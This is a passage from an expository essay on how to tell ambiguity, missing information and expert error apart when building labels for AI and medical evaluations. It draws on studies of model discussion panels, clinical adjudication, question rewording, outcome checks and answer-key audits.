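Discussion led the models to change 88 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. OpenAI's model became less accurate, giving up 26 right answers and correcting only 16 wrong ones. DeepSeek's gave up three and corrected nine. The mistakes of OpenAI's model also overlapped least with those of the others. Kota suggests that the model gave up correct minority answers because two models with similar blind spots both disagreed with it.

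The system with discussion was right on 76.1% of questions and the one without on 82.9%. Discussion caused a net loss of only two right answers out of 3,567, far too few to explain this gap, which Kota attributes to persuasive wrong arguments. The gap was there before the models read each other's reasons. When all three models agreed from the start, they were right 80.2% of the time in the system with discussion and 88.3% in the other. The two systems used different prompts, which may be the cause.

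The more useful result is how little the agreement reached through discussion was worth.

| When the three models agreed | Questions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 1,002 | 80.2% |
| Only after discussion | 58 | 56.9% |
| Never (majority answer used) | 129 | 52.7% |

The difference between the last two rows is well within chance, and guessing would be right about half the time.

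Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a more careful kind of discussion in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In debate, a well-known proposal for doing this, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. In disagreement resolution, the two models instead look for the crux, the premise or step on which they differ. After each exchange, a model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then gives a final answer.

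The researchers tested this on 620 hard exam questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. Small models acting as judges averaged 19.6% on their own, 49.2% after a debate, 57.0% after reading separate arguments from models that never interacted, and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. Always choosing the answer of the stronger model in each pair would have scored higher, at 64.6%, though a judge may not know which model is stronger.

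The method is supposed to work because honest, well-calibrated models move towards the truth. A model's β is the average squared difference between its confidence in the correct answer and the outcome, which is 1 if it chooses that answer and 0 if it doesn't. Jiang and colleagues prove that both models end on the correct answer with probability at least 1 − 8β, using the higher of the two models' β values. This guarantees nothing once β reaches 1/8. In the experiments, the average β over each model's moves was between 0.24 and 0.27. A model that always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, so the models' stated confidence was almost no guide to whether they were right.

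The pairs of models ended in agreement at least 96% of the time, and the judge almost always accepted the agreed answer. In more than a third of the discussions, both models agreed on a wrong answer, which the paper calls an agreement trap. On the hardest exam, judges who relied on discussions between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were right only 38% of the time, although one of the two models had started with the correct answer to every question. GPT-4o adopted the other model's answer in 86% of its moves, so the high rate of agreement is partly due to how readily it switched.

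The design also assumes that one of the two answers is correct. The models had no option to mark both as defensible, and models that switched this readily would probably have agreed just as often on ambiguous questions.

### Open splits and settled mistakes

A panel can stay split on an unambiguous question, and it can also agree on a wrong answer. Both happened with the prediction-market questions, all of which had known outcomes. The models stayed split on 129 of these questions, and of the 58 they settled by discussion, they got 25 wrong. Some of these errors occurred because the models lacked information. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell had hosted an episode in the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. He had, but none of the ten articles about the season's hosts mentioned him, and all three models answered no.

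Some disagreements also remain unresolved for reasons unrelated to the item. One worker in the crowd-work study complained of colleagues who replied with a single word. If a discussion ends because someone stopped replying, the remaining disagreement is not evidence that the item is ambiguous.

Even careful medical adjudication leaves mistakes in the reference answers. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), pairs of oncologists answered 500 questions about the records of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They agreed on 65.2% of the questions, and a senior haematologist reviewed the rest. Of the adjudicated disagreements, 39.2% were between interchangeable answers, 36.4% were clinically insignificant and only 8.4% were clinically significant.

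An AI system later disagreed with the reference answer on 115 of the 469 questions that remained after exclusions, and the same haematologist reviewed those cases. The reference answer was wrong in 11 of them, and both answers were defensible in another 39. The haematologist did not review the questions on which the system matched the reference, so some of those reference answers may also be wrong.

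Experts can also reach agreement by deciding on a shared cut-off. The five physicians in the urgency item might do this and send the woman to the emergency department. Their agreement would not show that the two who would have let her wait had made an error, and the reference answer would be of little use to a model unless the cut-off came with it.

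## Supplying missing information and rewording the question

A panel can change an item and see whether the disagreement goes away, instead of trying to change the experts' minds through adjudication. If new facts bring the experts to one answer, they probably lacked information. If two reworded versions of the question each get a near-unanimous answer, and the answers differ, the original was ambiguous and the experts had been answering different questions.

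Both tests need a comparison group, because some experts would change their answers on a second reading anyway (occasion noise). Part of the panel should therefore judge the original item again while the rest judge the new version.

### Adding facts

Suppose the man in the X-ray item had his film taken a few hours after his first symptoms, and five radiologists split three to two on whether he has pneumonia. A second film, taken two days later, shows a large patch, and all five say yes. If the second film had been clear and the man well again, all five would have said no. The radiologists understood the question the same way throughout and lacked only a fact about the man's lungs.

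New facts can also end a disagreement that came from an error. If two radiologists overlooked a patch behind the heart, a CT scan will reveal it, even though it was already visible on the first film. To tell errors from ambiguous films, a hospital could collect many such films and compare the radiologists' first answers with the CT results. If even the best radiologists did no better than someone who had read only the notes about fever and cough, the films did not settle the question.

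A difference in standards can disappear in the same way. If another blood test raised the woman's estimated risk in the urgency item from 0.5% to 10%, all five physicians would send her to the emergency department, but they would still disagree about the next patient with a risk of 0.5%.

Before supplying more information, a panel can also ask its experts whether the material they have is enough. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), two psychiatrists separately judged whether each of 1,048 case descriptions supported a diagnosis. They agreed on 90.4% of them, so experts can often recognise missing information without first disagreeing about the answer.

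But how much information is enough can depend on the standard an expert applies. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) had two oncologists check 50 reference labels in a safety test of AI advice on cancer treatment. One matched all 50 and the other matched 34. Seven of the 16 mismatches concerned missing clinical information. In those cases, the first oncologist had applied the test's definitions strictly, while the second may have followed doctors' preferences in practice, where they often have to act on incomplete records.

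Han, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Follow-up Evaluation in the Diagnostic Algorithm*, applied the added-information test to 56 patients who had inflamed or scarred lungs with no known cause. Four lung specialists diagnosed each patient from the records of the first admission, then again with records added from a later admission, on average seven months afterwards. Their agreement, corrected for chance, rose from 0.35 to 0.62. Consensus rose for 28 patients and fell for three.

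Agreement rose most for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs, from 0.13 to 0.61. Some of the early disagreement was probably about the consequences of the diagnosis rather than the facts. The disease is hard to distinguish from a milder condition that doctors treat with steroids, and China had not yet approved the newer drugs for fibrosis. Han and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have preferred the milder diagnosis so that their patients could get treatment.

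The study had no comparison group that judged the first records twice, and the specialists also met to agree on a joint diagnosis for each patient, so repetition and discussion may explain some of the improvement. The same is true of *Idiopathic interstitial pneumonia*, an earlier study by Flaherty, King and colleagues (2004). Seven specialists received information on 58 cases step by step, and their agreement rose from 0.39 to 0.88, according to the review *The Evolving Concept of the Multidisciplinary Approach in the Diagnosis and Management*. Biopsy results had the greatest effect on the final diagnosis, but the specialists also talked to each other during the process.

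### Facts about the person asking

Sometimes the missing facts concern the person who asked the question. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) give the example "Is coffee good for you?", where a good answer for most people could be bad advice for someone with high blood pressure. They took questions like this from standard tests of AI models and added invented answers to follow-up questions, such as whether the user had high blood pressure. Three people then compared two models' replies to each question.

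The added context raised the raters' agreement by 3 to 9 percentage points, but the gain was clearly beyond chance for only one of three pairs of models. Context also sometimes changed which model raters preferred. Without it, they chose Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash over OpenAI's GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When both the models and the raters had the context, the raters chose GPT-4o by 53% to 33%.

If a real person with a known blood pressure asked about coffee, the panel split because it lacked information that her medical record can supply. If the question is about people in general, adding "I have high blood pressure" replaces it with a narrower question. Malaviya and colleagues tried only one invented context per question, so the raters' agreement on each question applies to one imaginary user.

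Experts may also agree on an answer that they would reject if they had more information. In *Context Does Matter* (2024), annotators rated replies in conversations after seeing different amounts of the earlier dialogue. They agreed more when they saw more of it, but their ratings also changed. In one comparison, ratings made with no earlier dialogue matched those made with the most dialogue only 14.63% of the time. A panel that rechecks only the items it disagreed on will miss these cases.

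### Rewording the question

Suppose a woman bruised her chest in a car crash yesterday, and her X-ray shows a shadow that looks like pneumonia but is probably a bruise on the lung. Five radiologists split three to two on "Does this film show pneumonia?" The organisers then ask two clearer questions. All five say yes to "Does this film have the appearance that radiologists classify as pneumonia?" and no to "Does this patient probably have an infection?" None of them had misread the film, and more skill at reading X-rays could not have settled the original question.

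Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, ran this test on sentences. Their AmbiEnt dataset contains 1,645 pairs of a text and a statement, with the same three labels as VariErr ("follows", "contradicts" and "neither"). Linguistics students and the researchers marked 35.2% of the pairs as ambiguous and wrote a clearer version for each reading. Nine online workers then labelled each ambiguous pair in its original wording and in the clearer versions.

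| Text and statement | Original wording | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is March, and a couple plan to marry next December. Statement: the wedding is next year. | 3 follows, 2 neither, 4 contradicts | "December next year": 9 follows | "The coming December": 9 contradicts |
| John and Anna are married. Statement: they are not a couple. | 5 neither, 4 contradicts | "Both married": 7 neither, 2 follows | "Married to each other": 9 contradicts |
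| Many schools have banned a novel. Statement: the novel "has not been banned in many schools". | 4 neither, 5 contradicts | Many schools have not banned it: 9 neither | It is false that many schools have banned it: 9 contradicts |

Agreement on the ambiguous pairs was 0.12 with the original wording and 0.67 with the clearer versions. Some disagreements remained. Two workers wrongly thought that if John and Anna are "both married", they must not be a couple, though they could be married to each other.

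The result is good evidence that ambiguous wording can produce a split that looks like poor work, and that the same people will agree once the wording is clear. We can't infer from it how many ordinary splits have this cause, because Liu and colleagues tested only pairs they had already judged ambiguous, and got most of their material by imitating examples on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

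The wording of the new versions also matters, because someone who wants two unanimous answers can nearly always get them by writing the answer into the question. In the ChaosNLI item about the woman on a bench with headphones, everyone would probably agree that she *may* be listening to music and that she is not *certain* to be. But the instructions asked whether the statement was definitely correct, so the "may" version asks a different question, and agreement on it doesn't show whether the original was ambiguous.

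A panel has to check that each reworded version is a fair reading of the original. Liu and colleagues did this by asking workers whether the original sentence could have each meaning. The workers accepted 96.7% of the linguists' readings, but also 46.7% of the decoys, which came from translating the sentence into Yoruba and back. Some of the decoys may have been reasonable paraphrases, but the workers may also have been too willing to say yes. It would be safer to ask the person who wrote the question, or to ask the experts which reading they had in mind before they see the alternatives.

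The ambiguous word can also be in the instructions. For *COBIAS* (2024), annotators had to decide whether context was relevant to a sentence, and their agreement was −0.08, slightly worse than chance. One annotator answered yes 95.8% of the time. The researchers learned from interviews that the annotators understood "context" in different ways, which collecting more votes would not have revealed.

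When experts may be applying different standards, each new version of the question can state a cut-off. The five physicians in the urgency item could answer twice, once for a patient who accepts a risk of 0.1% and once for one who accepts 1%. If all five say "today" to the first and "she can wait" to the second, they agree about her risk and differ only in how much risk they accept. If they still split with a fixed cut-off, they disagree about how large her risk is, and at least some of them have estimated it wrongly.

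### Choosing a remedy from the first ratings

Testing every split this way takes a lot of work, so *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tried to choose a remedy from the first round of ratings. Each rater marked the range of ratings they found acceptable on a scale. Wide ranges mean that individual raters are unsure, while narrow ranges that are far apart mean that the raters are confident but disagree.

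On a scale from 0 to 1, the ambiguity score is the average width of the ranges. The disagreement score compares the ranges' actual overlap with the overlap expected by chance for ranges of that width. Suppose two raters mark 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8. The ambiguity is 0.2. The ranges don't overlap, while chance would give an overlap of 0.2, so the disagreement is also 0.2. If both raters mark 0.2 to 0.8, ambiguity rises to 0.6 and disagreement falls to −0.4.

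In this method, "ambiguity" means doubt within a single rater, which can come from missing information as easily as from a question with two meanings. If two radiologists had each settled on a different meaning of "pneumonia", they would mark narrow, separate ranges, which would produce a high disagreement score rather than a high ambiguity score.

Chen and Zhang tested two remedies by having raters score 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 online comments for toxicity. The first remedy gave raters context, either an example sentence for each word or the comment that the writer was replying to. For the second, other workers discussed the items and wrote general guidelines, which new raters then received.

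Context reduced ambiguity on the most ambiguous tenth of the items by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. Guidelines reduced disagreement on the tenth with the most disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Each tenth had only five items, and items chosen for extreme scores usually score less extremely the next time. But that would have made context and guidelines look equally effective, whereas only context reduced ambiguity, and only guidelines reduced disagreement, by an amount clearly beyond chance.

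Adding context to every item slightly raised average disagreement in both tasks, although the increases could have been due to chance. Chen and Zhang suggest that once raters knew what a comment was replying to, they became surer of its meaning but disagreed in new ways about what counts as toxic. On the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines made raters less sure of their own answers, perhaps because they now had more kinds of similarity to consider. When a simulation gave each uncertain item its matching remedy, average scores improved on both measures, but the gains could have been due to chance.

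### Medical uncertainty and divided physicians

Borgohain and Mariathas, who found that physicians split on 22.5% of HealthBench's 29,511 cases, also looked for the source of the variation in the labels. They divided the variance in 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians into three parts:

| Source | Share of variance in the labels |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the label | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the reply had to meet | 15.8% |
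| Unexplained | 81.8% |

The small share for physicians means few were consistently strict or lenient. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so hiring different graders would probably not help much. The criterion's share mostly reflects that some criteria are easier to meet than others. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the splits themselves, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation.

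They interpret the unexplained 81.8% of the variance as noise in physicians' judgments, but part of it must come from replies that were plainly good or bad. Two physicians labeled the same case differently about 22% of the time, which corresponds to a within-case variance of 0.11, or about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% that comes from some physicians being stricter than others leaves about 58% for disagreement over particular cases. The rest of the unexplained variance, about 23% of the total, comes from differences between replies that the physicians agreed about.

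Split rates by type of uncertainty are more useful for choosing a remedy. The rate was 28.0% with missing context or unclear phrasing, 13.4% with medical ambiguity alone and 13.2% with neither. HealthBench calls missing context and unclear phrasing reducible uncertainty, and medical ambiguity irreducible uncertainty. The odds of a split were 2.55 times as high with reducible uncertainty as with none.

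Whether medical uncertainty splits a panel depends on what the physicians are asked. Suppose two physicians both think a treatment has a 50% chance of working. They will disagree half the time if each has to guess whether it works, but they will give the same answer if they are asked whether the reply admits that the evidence is mixed.

Experts can also agree on why a case is uncertain and still choose different answers. In *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), five emergency physicians judged how urgently patients needed care. For 20 of the most divisive cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read the physicians' ratings, described the main source of uncertainty and chose an answer. Another physician rated the description at least 4 out of 5 in all 20 cases, but agreed with the model's answer in ten and with the panel's middle answer in six.

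The word "irreducible" also needs care. *ClinAlign* (2026), which sorts health questions into similar categories, uses it for uncertainty that no one can resolve remotely, without an examination or a test. By that definition, the X-ray item with the early film is irreducible in a chat, although a CT scan could resolve it the same afternoon.

The evidence that missing information causes splits is also limited, because most cases had two graders and only 3.4% of the variation in splits was explained. Nobody supplied the missing context to see whether the physicians would then agree. HealthBench conversations that lack context often test whether the model asks for it, and the criteria about asking had the highest split rate, 30.0%. Physicians may have disagreed about how many questions a good reply should ask, which more facts about the patient would not necessarily settle.

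### When a rule ends the split

Writing a guideline is like rewording every item in a task at once. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement between AI models to find where a guideline needed work. Two education experts had spent six months writing the guideline, which sorts what maths tutors say into 29 types of teaching move. The researchers had six models from different companies label 6,595 remarks using its earliest version. They then tried several ways of revising it using the remarks on which the models disagreed most.

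| Guide | Accuracy of the models' combined labels |
|---|---|
| Earliest version | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | 53.1% |
| Revised by a model, with experts editing part of it | 53.7% |
| Revised using experts' answers to a model's questions | 60.5% |
| Revised using experts' labels and reasons for disputed remarks | 64.9% |
| The experts' own version after six months | 57.8% |

In the most successful method, each expert spent about three hours labelling 60 disputed remarks, without seeing the models' answers, and explaining each choice. A model then rewrote the guide. The experts estimated that they had each spent about 300 hours on the original six-month project, but the two figures aren't comparable because they drew on what they had learned in that project for the three-hour task.

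The scores measure agreement with labels the same two experts had agreed on earlier. The experts never updated those labels, even when they later changed the guide, so the final guide may have scored lower because it departed from their older decisions. He and colleagues also counted only the first label for the 6.1% of remarks to which the experts had given more than one. The study is therefore good evidence that disagreement between models can show experts where to spend their time, but not that the experts' categories are right.

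The model that revised the guide on its own could identify which categories caused trouble, but it had no information about where the experts wanted to draw the boundaries between them. If a tutor's remark is both a hint and a question, somebody has to decide which label takes priority, because further study of the transcript won't settle it.

The same is true of many rules that end a split. A guideline in Chen and Zhang's study counted antonyms such as "light" and "dark" as similar. Raters who follow it will give such pairs higher scores and may agree more, without having learned anything new about the words. The opposite rule could also have ended the split. A model trained on either set of ratings would learn a convention and would do worse when tested on the other set.

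Other rules help experts find a fact. "Always check behind the heart" would make radiologists agree more often because more of them would see the patch. "Ignore the area behind the heart" might produce just as much agreement, with everyone calling the film clear. CT scans of the same patients would show which rule was better, but the radiologists' votes would not.

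## Checking answers against outcomes, proofs and sources

A CT scan can show whether there is an infection behind the heart, regardless of how many radiologists saw one on the X-ray. Some other questions can be checked by finding out whether a patient who was sent home came back ill, having a computer verify each step of a mathematical proof, or seeing whether a published source supports a claim. These checks can show that the whole panel was wrong, whereas an adjudicated answer is still the panel's opinion.

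Checking diagnoses against outcomes is harder than it looks because doctors act on their diagnoses, which changes the outcomes observed.

### Separating skill from cut-offs

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) used patients' later diagnoses to separate differences in skill among radiologists at the US Veterans Health Administration from differences in their cut-offs for diagnosing pneumonia. They counted a miss when a patient left the emergency department without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within ten days. Each X-ray usually went to whichever radiologist was on call, so all the radiologists at a hospital should have had about the same share of patients with pneumonia.

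Suppose two radiologists, Farah and Greg, each read films for 1,000 similar patients, 50 of whom have pneumonia. The table shows Farah's results and two possible sets of results for Greg.

| | Diagnoses | Misses | Pneumonia caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 89 | 10 | 40 | 49 |
| Greg, if he misses 5 | 123 | 5 | 45 | 78 |
| Greg, if he misses 15 | 123 | 15 | 35 | 88 |

If Greg misses five patients, he catches five more than Farah but raises 29 more false alarms. He could be just as skilled and have a lower cut-off for making a diagnosis. When an equally skilled radiologist lowers the cut-off, each extra diagnosis is either a real case or a false alarm, so misses can't rise. If Greg misses 15 patients, he has both more misses and more false alarms than Farah. Wanting to avoid misses can't explain that, so he must be less skilled.

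The real data looked like the last row. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th raised the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. But radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also tended to miss more of it. Among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, miss rates still differed by 0.7 percentage points between the 10th and 90th percentiles. In the full model, differences in skill explained 78% of the variation in outcomes, twice their share of the variation in diagnoses.

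A hospital that looked only at diagnosis rates might tell all its radiologists to diagnose pneumonia equally often. According to Chan and colleagues, that could leave patients worse off, because less skilled radiologists have good reason to diagnose it more often. Training those radiologists would help their patients more than requiring equal rates.

The method often can't detect false alarms, because once a patient has taken antibiotics and recovered, doctors often can't tell whether she ever had pneumonia. We know the number of false alarms in the table only because the example sets the number of sick patients at 50. Chan and colleagues had to estimate the share of patients who had pneumonia. They estimated 5.1%, but the diagnosis and miss rates alone would have allowed anything from 1.5% to 7.3%. The comparison of misses is the most secure part of the result because it doesn't depend on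 this estimate, though it does depend on patients returning to a Veterans hospital and on the second doctor getting the diagnosis right.

In some of the patients who came back, no one could have seen pneumonia on the first film because the disease was at too early a stage or developed later. The model allows for a share of such cases. For a single film, a later diagnosis doesn't show whether a radiologist who said no made an error or faced an information gap. Outcomes give evidence of error when, across many comparable patients, some radiologists avoid misses that others make.

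### Outcomes for only some of the patients

In the urgency item, the outcome is often missing for a different reason. A cardiac test can reveal a blocked artery, but only in patients a doctor chose to test. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A model trained on the tested patients may rate an untested woman as high-risk when the doctor could see that she was not, perhaps from how she looked or described her pain.

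In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer trained a model to predict from patients' records whether a test for heart attack would find a blockage worth treating. They then looked for patients whose testing didn't match their predicted risk. Test results showed that tested patients with low predicted risk rarely benefited. Untested patients with high predicted risk had no results to check, so the researchers looked at what happened to them next, and many went on to have serious heart problems or die. If doctors had left them untested because of a reassuring sign that wasn't in the records, those patients should have done better.

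They also compared emergency shifts that tested more patients with shifts that tested fewer. Patients don't choose their shift according to how often its doctors order tests, so this comparison comes close to an experiment. It also supported the conclusion that doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones.

A difference in how much risk doctors accept can't easily explain why the same doctor tests low-risk patients and leaves high-risk ones untested. Suppose 100 patients have a 1% risk and another 100 have a 10% risk, and a doctor tests half of each group. A doctor who accepts little risk would test everyone, one who accepts more would test only the second group, and one who accepts a great deal would test nobody. No cut-off would lead a doctor to test half of each group, unless the doctor has information that distinguishes higher-risk from lower-risk patients within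 the groups. The outcomes of the untested patients count against that explanation, which leaves errors in judging risk as the likely cause. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to typical signs such as chest pain.

Among the five physicians who split on the urgency item, this approach could show whether those who would send the woman to hospital also rank other patients' risks badly, but not that their risk cut-off for sending patients to hospital is wrong.

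### Signals that experts do not look for

Research on knee X-rays shows why a film can contain useful information even when the best radiologists reading it do no better than someone who has read only the patient's notes.

Among 4,172 Americans who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it, Black patients reported more pain than other patients, by 10.6 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 16.2. Radiologists' standard grades for X-ray damage accounted for only 9% of this gap. This could have suggested that the rest came from outside the knee, for instance from stress.

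Researchers then trained a neural network on 25,049 of these X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported, rather than the radiologists' grades. On X-rays from 1,295 patients not included in the training data, the network's predictions accounted for 43% of the gap. The predictions also worked among patients of the same race, so the network wasn't simply recognising race and predicting pain from that. The standard grades and other features that radiologists usually record explained only 73% of the variation in its predictions, so it was also using something else in the images.

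The choice of target mattered because a model trained to reproduce the radiologists' grades would have learned to ignore whatever they ignored, and its agreement with them would have looked like success. The mix of patients in the training data also mattered. Networks trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, while networks trained on the same amount of data from a mixed group accounted for 4.9 times as much on average.

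The result is weaker evidence about any particular knee. The network's predictions explained 16% of the variation in pain between observations, against 10% for the radiologists' grades, so most of the variation remained unexplained. The researchers also couldn't identify which features the network used. A panel that said it couldn't determine a patient's pain from the X-ray would usually have been right, but it would have been wrong to say that the X-ray contained no more information about pain than the grades did.

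When experts agree that nobody could answer an item from the material given, they are reporting the limits of the methods they know. A hospital can test their verdict by training a model on outcomes and checking it on new patients. If the model does better than chance on the "unanswerable" items, the material contained some of the information needed. If it doesn't, the panel may be right, or the model may have had too little data.

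### Diagnoses fixed by the end of the case

On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI agents imitate a panel of doctors by questioning the patient, ordering tests and debating possible diagnoses. The system could ask for missing information, unlike a radiologist looking at a single film.

The hard cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier report on the system, explains how Microsoft turned 304 of the journal's clinicopathological conferences into simulated encounters. In these conferences, a doctor reasons through a real case and the final diagnosis follows, usually with laboratory or tissue findings to support it. The system or physician being tested starts with a little of the case and decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop.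 A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case and releases findings on request. Another language model scores how closely each answer matches the diagnosis published with the case, which counts as the correct answer.

MAI-DxO was right on 83% of these cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could look things up. On more ordinary emergency department cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. These results are a better basis for claiming to surpass doctors than CheXNet's were, because a diagnosis confirmed by tissue doesn't depend on how a group of doctors read the same material.

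The comparison group was weaker than the headline suggests. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says the group included none of the specialists or multidisciplinary teams who normally handle such difficult cases. It also reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that Microsoft's arrangement of agents added to it. In the 2025 tests, the arrangement raised the accuracy of off-the-shelf models by an average of 11 percentage points.

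The emergency cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a dataset of hospital records. Hospital staff enter the diagnoses in such records, and not all of them rest on a confirming test. An unnoticed wrong diagnosis would stay in the record, so a system's correct answer could be marked wrong. The simulation also did not show whether patients would do better. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that a hospital study is planned.

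Unlike many panel items, the journal's cases normally end with a diagnosis, so cases that nobody ever solved are mostly absent. The 83% score therefore measures how often the system finds an answer that doctors eventually reached, but not whether it would recognise a case with no answer.

### A hypothesis that most experts would have backed

Mathematics offers a stricter check. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three of the variables. Trying all the possibilities takes about 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had found faster algorithms, but the running time of each still grew like cⁿ for some constant c greater than 1. Around 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi formulated the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that exponential growth was unavoidable, meaning that for some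 c above 1, no algorithm could always finish within about cⁿ steps.

Complexity theorists mostly leaned towards believing the hypothesis. In *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2019), Ryan Williams, a leading researcher on algorithms for such problems, gave it a 70% chance of being true. He gave only 25% to a stronger version, on which researchers had also built many results.

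Both were false. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation, with a proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic published its own algorithm. An internal Claude model had found the core of that algorithm on 16 October without human input. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

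Williams's 70% was not a blunder, because about three in ten statements that deserve a 70% rating should turn out false. But if five theorists had all held his view and had to answer yes or no, they would have voted 5–0 for a false statement. If each expert is right 70% of the time, Condorcet's formula gives a 99% chance that such a vote is right. That figure would have been far too high, because the formula assumes independent votes and the five would have relied on the same evidence, mainly the long failure to find a much faster algorithm.

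The case also blurs the line between expert error and an information gap. Refuting the hypothesis required no new measurement, and anyone with paper and enough ability could in principle have done it in 1999. By a strict definition, an expert who believed the hypothesis was making an error. In practice, nobody could reach the answer from the available material until a person or system could reason well enough. The knee X-rays also show that whether the material settles a question depends partly on who is examining it.

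A computer check removes the need to trust whoever wrote the proof, but it doesn't check that the formal statement means what people intended. A proof assistant such as Lean can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem, as Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) point out in *Theoria*. This risk was small for 3-SAT because all researchers share an exact definition of the problem. Someone would have to choose one meaning of "Does this film show pneumonia?" before it could be written in a formal language, and the computer would then check the answer only for that meaning.

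### Auditing an answer key

Published sources can be used to check answers when no outcome or formal proof is available. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that experts in many fields wrote to be too hard for the AI models of the time. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI systems for science, compared the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers with the scientific literature, using an AI agent to search the papers and its own experts to check a sample. It concluded that published evidence directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. The exam's makers later had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%.

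One question that FutureHouse criticised was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Laboratories have made only a handful of its atoms, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second, and chemists expect it to be a solid at room temperature. Whether it counts depends on the meaning of "gas" and "on Earth", so the official answer might be wrong or the question ambiguous. A literature search can supply the facts about oganesson but not what the question's author meant by those words.

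The makers' selection method probably increased the share of bad answers. A question qualified only if leading models got it wrong, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the official answer is mistaken. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and the models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. If the models never match a wrong official answer, all 50 faulty questions remain too, and the share of wrong answers rises from 5% to 21%. Expert reviewers could remove some faulty questions after this filter, but their instructions didn't require them to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

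A later project, HLE-Verified, sorted the exam's questions into those that passed a review, those that needed revision and those that remained uncertain. Saldivar and Slivinski used the questions that passed to test Theoria, their system for deciding when to trust a model's answer. Theoria rewrites the answer as a series of small steps, each of which must be supported by a citation, a computation or a fact stated in the question. AI judges then check whether that support justifies every change made in the step. Theoria withholds the answer if the judges find a fault it can't repair.

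The step-by-step format helps most with faults that are easy to overlook in ordinary prose. In a test with 95 proofs that each contained one planted error, step-by-step judges caught 29 of 32 hidden assumptions and all 20 invented citations. A judge that read each whole proof at once caught 20 of the hidden assumptions and 18 of the invented citations. Both caught 19 of 20 arithmetic errors. The same model judged in both conditions, so the difference comes from how the proofs were laid out and checked.

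Theoria certified its answers to 105 of 185 exam questions and declined the other 80. Ninety-six of the certified answers matched the official key and nine didn't. Four AI judges, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, reviewed those nine. They voted once without knowing which answer came from the key and once with the answers labelled, and could also call a case ambiguous.

The judges clearly favored Theoria's answer in two cases and the key's in one. The paper describes the other six as genuinely ambiguous, which is more than the votes support. It put a case in this group whenever the same side failed to get at least three of the four votes in both rounds. On one of the six, the judges split two to two both times and nobody called it ambiguous. Only one case got four "ambiguous" votes in both rounds. On another, three judges preferred Theoria's answer when the labels were hidden, but only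 one did once they knew which answer was official. The judges who switched may have deferred to the key, or they may just have wavered.

Saldivar and Slivinski also report a "favorable" score of 105 out of 105, which counts every defensible certified answer as correct. By their own review, the score can be at most 104, because none of the four judges sided with Theoria on the case decided in favor of the answer key. The strict score of 96 out of 105 (91.4%) is probably too low, because it counts every disagreement with the key as an error. Some doubt also remains about the judges, which came from the same companies as the models in the main test and may share their mistakes.

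### Rechecking only the disagreements

The judges re-examined only the nine answers that differed from the key, not the 96 that matched it. The haematologist in the myeloma study also reviewed only the disagreements. Medical statisticians call this practice discrepant analysis. In *The Lancet* in 1996, Alula Hadgu criticised its use in evaluating new tests for chlamydia. These tests detected the bacterium's genetic material and sometimes found infections that the older method, growing the bacterium in a laboratory, had missed. Researchers therefore ran a further test on only the samples where the two methods disagreed, and changed the reference result if the further test supported the new one.

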